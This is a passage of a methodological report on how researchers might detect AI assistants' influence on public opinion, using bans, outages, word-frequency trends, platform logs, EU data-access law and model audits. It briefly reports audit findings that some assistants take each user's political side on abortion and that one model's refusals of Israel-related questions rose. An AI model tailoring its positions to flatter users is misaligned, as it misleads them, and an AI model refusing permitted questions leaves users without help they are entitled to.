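Subtracting a comparison series, such as a second question or a second country, can remove the effect of a shock like a war or an election, but researchers would have to assume that the shock moved both series by the same amount. The subtraction also adds the comparison series' sampling error, which raises the minimum detectable step from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

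### Bans, outages and staggered launches

A sudden loss of access is easier to date than gradual adoption. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and service returned about four weeks later. Several studies have used the ban to measure how much software developers depended on the chatbot.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, and then recovered. The evidence for this drop is weaker than its size suggests, because they tested four measures of output in two groups of users and only this result was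 significant. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

They also found that Italians quickly turned to tools for getting round internet restrictions. Google searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose compared with a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. The ban was also partial because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the end of the ban as a second test, comparing Italian developers with those in France or Portugal before, during and after it. An unrelated event might coincide with the start of a ban, but it is less likely to reverse when the ban ends.

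None of these studies measured beliefs, and a ban of this length would have revealed little about them. Suppose 10% of Italians used ChatGPT, half of them bypassed the ban, and a month's use would have shifted each of the others by one point. The ban would then change average opinion by 0.05 points. Researchers polling Italy and a neighbouring country before and during the ban would need about 31 million people, more than half of Italy's population, in each of the four polls to detect that change. People also keep some of their beliefs when they lose access, so the true change would be smaller.

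ChatGPT outages are short but numerous. Researchers at Singapore Management University found that stock trading volume was roughly 10% below its average level during outages, after checking that no other services had failed at the same time. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Because the outages came at unrelated moments, no single election or price shock could explain a pattern across all of them. This method works for trading because exchanges record it continuously and traders react within minutes. It is less suited to opinion trends, because a two-hour outage removes less than 0.3% of a month's exposure to an assistant, and pollsters don't measure opinions on subjects like energy policy every few minutes.

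Staggered launches would suit belief studies better. If a company released an assistant in ten countries in ten different months, another cause could produce the same pattern only if it reached each country at about the time of the launch. Researchers would compare countries that had just received the assistant with those still waiting. But companies often delay launches because of local law or expected demand, which may be related to trends in opinion. Use of rival assistants in the waiting countries would also dilute the measured effect, as in a platform holdout.

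When one model replaces another, everyone who uses the product switches on a specific date, so researchers who know when each version was in service can test for a change in users' opinions at that date. Like a trial that compares two versions, this method cannot detect a shift in opinion that both models cause equally.

### Political comments on Reddit

One of the largest time-series studies of AI and politics reports an effect that may come from its method. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its words with those each party used in Congress in 2021. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release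 with the same months a year earlier.

Wang and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's release made liberal-leaning authors 0.0030 more liberal and conservative-leaning authors 0.0026 more conservative. These shifts are tiny on a two-point scale, but most comments score close to zero. They calculate that the shift would move a median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

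Adding up their regression coefficients shows where the effect comes from. The table gives each group's average slant relative to its level in autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to the end of November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| Following three months | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| Three months before ChatGPT's release | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
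| Three months after ChatGPT's release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

The two groups' opinions barely changed when ChatGPT came out. The estimated polarisation arises because both groups had moved towards the centre in the comparison year and did not do so again.

*Regression to the mean* could explain this. Wang and colleagues classified commenters as liberal or conservative from what they wrote between June and the start of December 2021. Some people would have landed in the liberal group because they happened to write unusually liberal comments in those months, and their later comments would drift back towards their normal level. The same would happen in the conservative group. Because the classification period ended almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, this drift would produce a sharp change in the comparison at the date when ChatGPT's effect should appear.

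The effect was about four times as large among less active commenters. Wang and colleagues argue that these people used ChatGPT more, citing changes in the length and predictability of their comments. Regression to the mean would produce the same difference, because classifications based on a handful of comments are less reliable. They found no polarisation when they moved the supposed release date to earlier months. But at a date one year earlier, regression to the mean would appear as movement towards the centre, so this check can't rule it out. Classifying commenters from comments written before both comparison years would be a better test.

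### Words that AI favours

Of all time series, those of word frequency show AI use most clearly. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, it extrapolated the trend in frequency from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. By combining many such words, the paper estimates that language models were used on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

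Extending a line from two points gave contradictory answers for nuclear power, but it works here because no plausible trend would have made "delves" 28 times as common. Kobak and colleagues could also distinguish AI from other events by the kind of word that became more common. The pandemic had popularised nouns about its subject matter, such as "coronavirus", whereas the words that rose in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives of style. A shift in support for nuclear power offers no similar clue to its cause.

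Rare words are also easier to track. If a word normally appears in one abstract in 10,000, a million abstracts should contain about 100 examples, with a standard error of about 10. Making the word 28 times as common adds 2,700 examples, or 270 standard errors, though the share of abstracts containing it rises by only 0.27 percentage points. The same rise would be about five standard errors in a poll of a million people on an evenly split question, and a sixth of one in a poll of 1,000. Campaigns, prices and party leaders also influence a contested belief, whereas few people had any reason to promote "delve".

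Writers can paste in AI text, so a change in written vocabulary may not reflect a change in the people writing. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech, and have since extended their study to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control from words it neither favours nor avoids, excluding close synonyms. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%).

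They also searched over dates to check for coincidence, refitting their model as if ChatGPT had been released in each of the other months. For the 28 dates whose follow-up period ended before the actual release, use of the words ChatGPT favours most did not accelerate on average. Acceleration appeared only when the follow-up period reached the actual release.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the synthetic control, as people learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI and OpenAI's newer models stopped using it so often. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. If a belief rose and fell like the use of "delve", a regression that allows for only one lasting change in slope could average the rise and the fall and detect no effect.

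An experiment with 496 people supports the claim that speakers absorb AI's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

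This shows that AI can influence people without their awareness, which makes an unnoticed influence on beliefs more plausible. But someone can start saying "mug" without changing her mind about anything, whereas a new opinion on abortion may conflict with her other beliefs and with those of her friends.

Political text can differ even more from its author's beliefs. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit replies they classified as AI-generated tended to agree with the post they answered, largely regardless of the commenter's own politics. The classification is uncertain because the detector they cite dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If the pattern is real, a conservative who uses ChatGPT to answer a liberal post may publish a liberal-sounding comment without becoming any less conservative.

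## Platform records and data-sharing arrangements

AI companies hold records that no survey can collect. When someone with an account asks ChatGPT about nuclear power, OpenAI can store the date, the model version, the question and the answer. Survey researchers have to guess most of this, and those guesses cause several of the biases in panels and user comparisons.

### What usage logs hold and lack

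| Record | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|
| When and how much a person used the assistant | People misreport their own use |
| Which model version answered | Surveys lump together models that behave differently |
| Topics of the conversations | Most users never ask about the issue in the survey |
| What the model said | Researchers don't know which way it leaned |

Accurate records of use help most when researchers study changes in use. In the earlier panel example, errors in survey reports shrank the estimate of a one-point effect to less than 0.4 points. If logs measure the same use with a reliability of 0.98, the measured change has a reliability of about 0.91, and the estimated effect is about 0.9 points.

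Topic records can reduce the required sample even further. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two model versions and surveys both groups. Among users who ask about a certain policy, average views differ by 0.08 SD between versions, but only 2.6% of users ask about it. Across all users, the difference is about 0.002 SD, and detecting it would require 7.2 million people under the two-group formula. If topic records identify the users who asked, 4,900 of them are enough, and a survey of about 190,000 users would include that many. This works only if the model version doesn't affect who asks about the policy.

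Companies use software to label conversations by topic, and the software makes errors. Suppose 1% of conversations concern politics, and the software correctly labels 95% of political conversations and 95% of all others. It will label 5.9% of conversations as political, and roughly five in six of those will be about something else. If each person had one conversation, a one-point effect among people who discussed politics would shrink to 0.16 points among people whose conversations were labeled political.

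Logs also leave out non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare research based on platform data to studying smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone. One company's logs omit use of rival assistants, so a customer who has moved most of her questions to another assistant appears to have nearly stopped using AI. Logs don't record beliefs, and requests don't always reflect the user's own views. For example, a man who asks for a letter opposing a wind farm may be writing it for his employer.

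### From consent to a linked record

Researchers can study beliefs alongside AI use by linking survey answers to platform logs. In a hypothetical study, a survey firm interviews 20,000 adults and asks those who use a chatbot for permission to link their answers to their usage records. Those who agree give the email address for their chatbot account. The survey firm and the AI company each convert the addresses they hold into codes with the same one-way function, and a third party matches the codes without seeing any addresses. The company then attaches monthly usage totals, by model and topic, and the researchers analyse the combined file on a secure server.

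| Step | Share who remain | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Adults interviewed | – | 20,000 |
| Use a chatbot | 50% | 10,000 |
| Have an account with this company | 60% | 6,000 |
| Agree to the linkage | 40% | 2,400 |
| Give an address that matches an account | 85% | 2,040 |
| Answer the second survey | 80% | 1,632 |

If the company had randomly given half of these 1,632 linked people a different model, and baseline answers explained half the variation, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.9 points. Detecting a one-point effect would take 39,200 linked people, and therefore about 480,000 first interviews. If one in ten of the 1,632 had discussed the survey's topic, a comparison within that group of 163 could reliably detect only effects of about 15 points or more.

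Requiring consent for the linkage can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. Suppose half of users trust AI, and the assistant shifts their beliefs by 1.5 points and everyone else's by 0.5, for an average of one point. If 60% of the trusting users and 20% of the others agree to the linkage, the average shift in the linked sample will be 1.25 points.

OpenAI has already linked user records to outside data, though not to beliefs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) matched about 130,000 users to data on their jobs and education inside a secure system that released only figures covering at least 100 people. A belief survey could use the same system, but in the hypothetical study, the 163 people who discussed the topic would split into two groups of about 80, too small for the system to release either group's average.

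### Who controls the data

Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT messages so that no researcher had to read them. In about 49% of messages, users asked for information or advice, and in 29% they sought practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to instructions. The classification has no separate category for politics, so it can't show how many users received political answers.

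Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, reported in *Elections and AI in 2024* that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% before the US election. Its *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) put emotional and personal conversations, including relationship advice and coaching, at 2.9%. Zu's figure of 3.9% for political content in public datasets is about eight times Anthropic's lower election figure. Both may be right, since politics is a broader category than elections and the users differ. But using one rather than the other to measure exposure would change the estimated population shift about eightfold.

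Outsiders can't resolve such differences by counting the conversations again, because the companies choose the categories and keep the conversations private. Other arrangements give outsiders more control but usually cover a less complete set of users.

| Arrangement | Independence | Coverage | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company study of its own logs | Low: the company chooses what to count and publish | Most users of one product | Wrong labels, excluded accounts |
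| Academic partnership | Medium: outsiders write the papers, but the company controls access | One product's users, sometimes with surveys | Company data processing, selective consent |
| Data donation | High: users give researchers their own files | Several products, but only volunteers | Selective volunteering, deleted chats |
| Public conversation dataset | High: anyone can repeat the analysis | Users of particular websites | Unusual users, usually no measure of belief |
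| Legal access | Medium to high: a regulator approves the request | Very large services in the EU | Company data processing, unknown gaps |

In data donation, participants download their chat histories from an AI assistant, remove anything they want to keep private, and upload the rest with their survey answers. They can do this for every assistant they use, so the data can include use that one company's logs don't cover. But people willing to share a year of conversations may be unusual users, and they may well have removed the conversations that most affected their views.

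Public datasets have similar selection effects. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. People who accept that offer may ask different questions from people who pay for a private account. Such datasets are still useful for testing topic-labeling software, because independent researchers can read the same conversations and check the labels.

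### Two lessons from Facebook

Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook, began in 2018 and promised data on links people had shared. It released its main dataset, covering about 38 million links, in early 2020. In September 2021 the New York Times reported, in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users. These were people whose political leanings Facebook couldn't detect from their activity. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the data with a separate report Facebook had published.

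Omitting this group can bias studies of persuasion. In the earlier example, a chatbot session moved close followers of politics by 0.1 SD and everyone else by 0.3 SD. A dataset that omitted everyone else would give an average of 0.1 SD, half the true figure. Adding respondents from the same dataset would not have revealed the error. Giglietto needed a second source, and AI researchers would need one too, such as donated chat histories or a company's published totals.

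The 2020 Meta partnership, which produced the deactivation and feed experiments, gave outside researchers more authority. The lead academic authors had the final say over analysis and wording, and Meta didn't pay them. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for future work. The academics depended on Meta's staff to handle the raw data and tell them what data existed.

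Facebook made dozens of emergency changes to its usual algorithm around the election, which later led to a dispute over the feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. In a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by at least 24% during this period. They warned that readers could misjudge how the algorithm normally works. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings in a published reply.

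Random assignment protects the comparison Guess and colleagues made between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it ran that autumn, but it doesn't show what the same experiment would have found in an ordinary year. A trial of an AI assistant would have the same problem if the company changed its default model halfway through. Dated version records for both groups would at least reveal the change.

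### What privacy noise costs

Facebook added random noise to the Social Science One counts so that nobody could work out whether a particular person had viewed or shared a link. The usual standard for this is *differential privacy*. A number called ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, and a smaller ε requires more noise. How much statistical power is lost depends on where the company adds the noise.

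One method protects each yes/no answer by flipping some answers at random before anyone sees them. For ε = 1, the company must flip a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+e}\approx 27\%$$

A true shift of one point then appears as 0.46 points, so the study needs about 367,000 people instead of 78,400, or 4.7 times as many.

Adding noise only to published totals reduces precision much less. With ε = 1, a common method gives each count a typical error of 1.4 people, which hardly matters in a group of 39,200. But each new question about the same people uses up part of the privacy limit. If the company divides ε = 1 equally among 100 questions, the typical error grows to 141 people, or 0.36 points, more than the group's sampling error of 0.25 points. Detecting a one-point effect would then take about 79,000 people in each group, twice as many as without noise.

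Evans and King (2023), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, show that when a company adds noise to its data to protect privacy, researchers can correct the resulting bias if they know how much noise the company added. Researchers can't recover the lost precision, so they should decide which few comparisons they need before they ask for data, as they would to limit false positives.

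### Access under EU law

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and likes, while Article 40(4) covers data that companies do not make public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the rules for using Article 40(4), took effect on 29 October 2025.

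Victor Alamercery, a European Commission representative, told a meeting in Paris that researchers may request internal platform data on what individuals saw and the results of algorithm tests, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Companies often test a new version on a random share of users, so these data could include randomized experiments that would be very useful for studying beliefs. However, the data would not measure users' beliefs unless the company had also surveyed the users.

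Platforms' internal data is difficult to get. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk about the conditions for access by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants need an academic affiliation, independence from commercial interests and detailed data-protection plans. They must study a "systemic risk" to the EU, a term that includes risks to elections, and apply separately for each service. They also have to describe data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial.

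One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the applicants' status and of adequate security, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. By 19 May, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing all of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

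Accounts from September 2026 conflict on whether any researcher has obtained vetted access to platform data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. Bruns, reporting Weller's talk twelve days later, writes that regulators had approved no applications for internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine may have been counting an application in progress. Neither account describes a dataset that a researcher has received.

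Requests for public data have been more successful, but results vary by platform. Bruns cites researchers' own reports that X refused about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about the same share. The European Commission has fined X, partly for restricting researchers' access. Public data are little help in studying chatbots, however, because most chatbot conversations are private.

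The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter obligations this adds (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*), so Claude and other stand-alone assistants were outside this tier at the time.

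The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this is only part of its user base, since many conversations involve no web search. They think the law may cover the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet decided. If the law covers only search, researchers could get records of searches about nuclear power but not of long conversations in which someone argued about it.

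### Recording what the models say

Researchers can record a model's answers without access to anyone's logs. In August 2026 Metaxa and Engler proposed permanent monitoring that would put the same questions to many models at least weekly, in many languages and on many devices. In August 2025 their own system detected a possible increase in how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused questions related to Israel, a kind of change that one-off audits could miss. They caution that such data can't prove why a model changed.

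Models can give different answers to identical questions, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each one 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a question half the time, 20 attempts measure its refusal rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Asking ten different questions on the same topic 20 times each would reduce that to about 3.5 points if the attempts were independent. Covering 300 topics this way every week for ten models would take about 31 million queries a year. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access and legislators to protect them from lawsuits.

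Without a dated record of the model's slant, analysts can attribute almost any result to AI. They can explain a leftward shift among users as persuasion by a left-leaning model, or a rightward shift as a reaction against it. If researchers record the slant and commit to a prediction before the survey, a shift in the opposite direction is evidence against that prediction.

Predicting the direction of an assistant's slant on each issue also adds power when the direction varies. Suppose researchers randomly assign 10,000 people to have access to an assistant or not, then ask about 40 evenly split issues. The assistant moves opinion by half a percentage point on every issue, to the left on 20 and to the right on 20, so the average movement is zero. A test of any single issue has only 8% power. If the researchers know the direction of each slant in advance, they can reverse the sign on half the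 issues and average all 40. If errors are independent across issues, the estimated effect then has a standard error of 0.16 points, and the test has 88% power.

In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. If the correlation is still 0.1 after the reversal, the power falls to 30%, which is nearly four times the power of a single-issue test with the same 10,000 people.

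Confounding is easier to recognise in observational studies that use a model's slant to predict opinion shifts on many issues. News about electricity prices may raise support for nuclear power in the month a new model appears, but it is much less likely to move opinion in the predicted direction on dozens of unrelated issues. General ideology could still produce such a pattern if the model leaned left on all of them, so the most informative issues are those where its slant departs from the usual party lines or changes between versions.

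Platform records have to include different kinds of users, because assistants adapt to the person asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, randomly varying the political views that the simulated user revealed in small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's assistant took each user's side, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. If people asked OpenAI's assistant and Gemma the same question about abortion, a researcher would predict a wider gap between political camps among OpenAI's users and little direct effect on Gemma's.

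The newer of two versions of xAI's Grok stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives. Timoneda argues that a single average slant score would miss this kind of change. To forecast the effect on the public, researchers also need to know who asks the model about an issue. If a model moves conservative users two points to the right and leaves liberals where they were, the average shift among users who ask is 1.2 points when 60% of them are conservative and 0.4 points when 20% are. Monitoring can measure how the model treats each kind of user, but the share who are conservative has to come from usage logs or from surveys linked to them.
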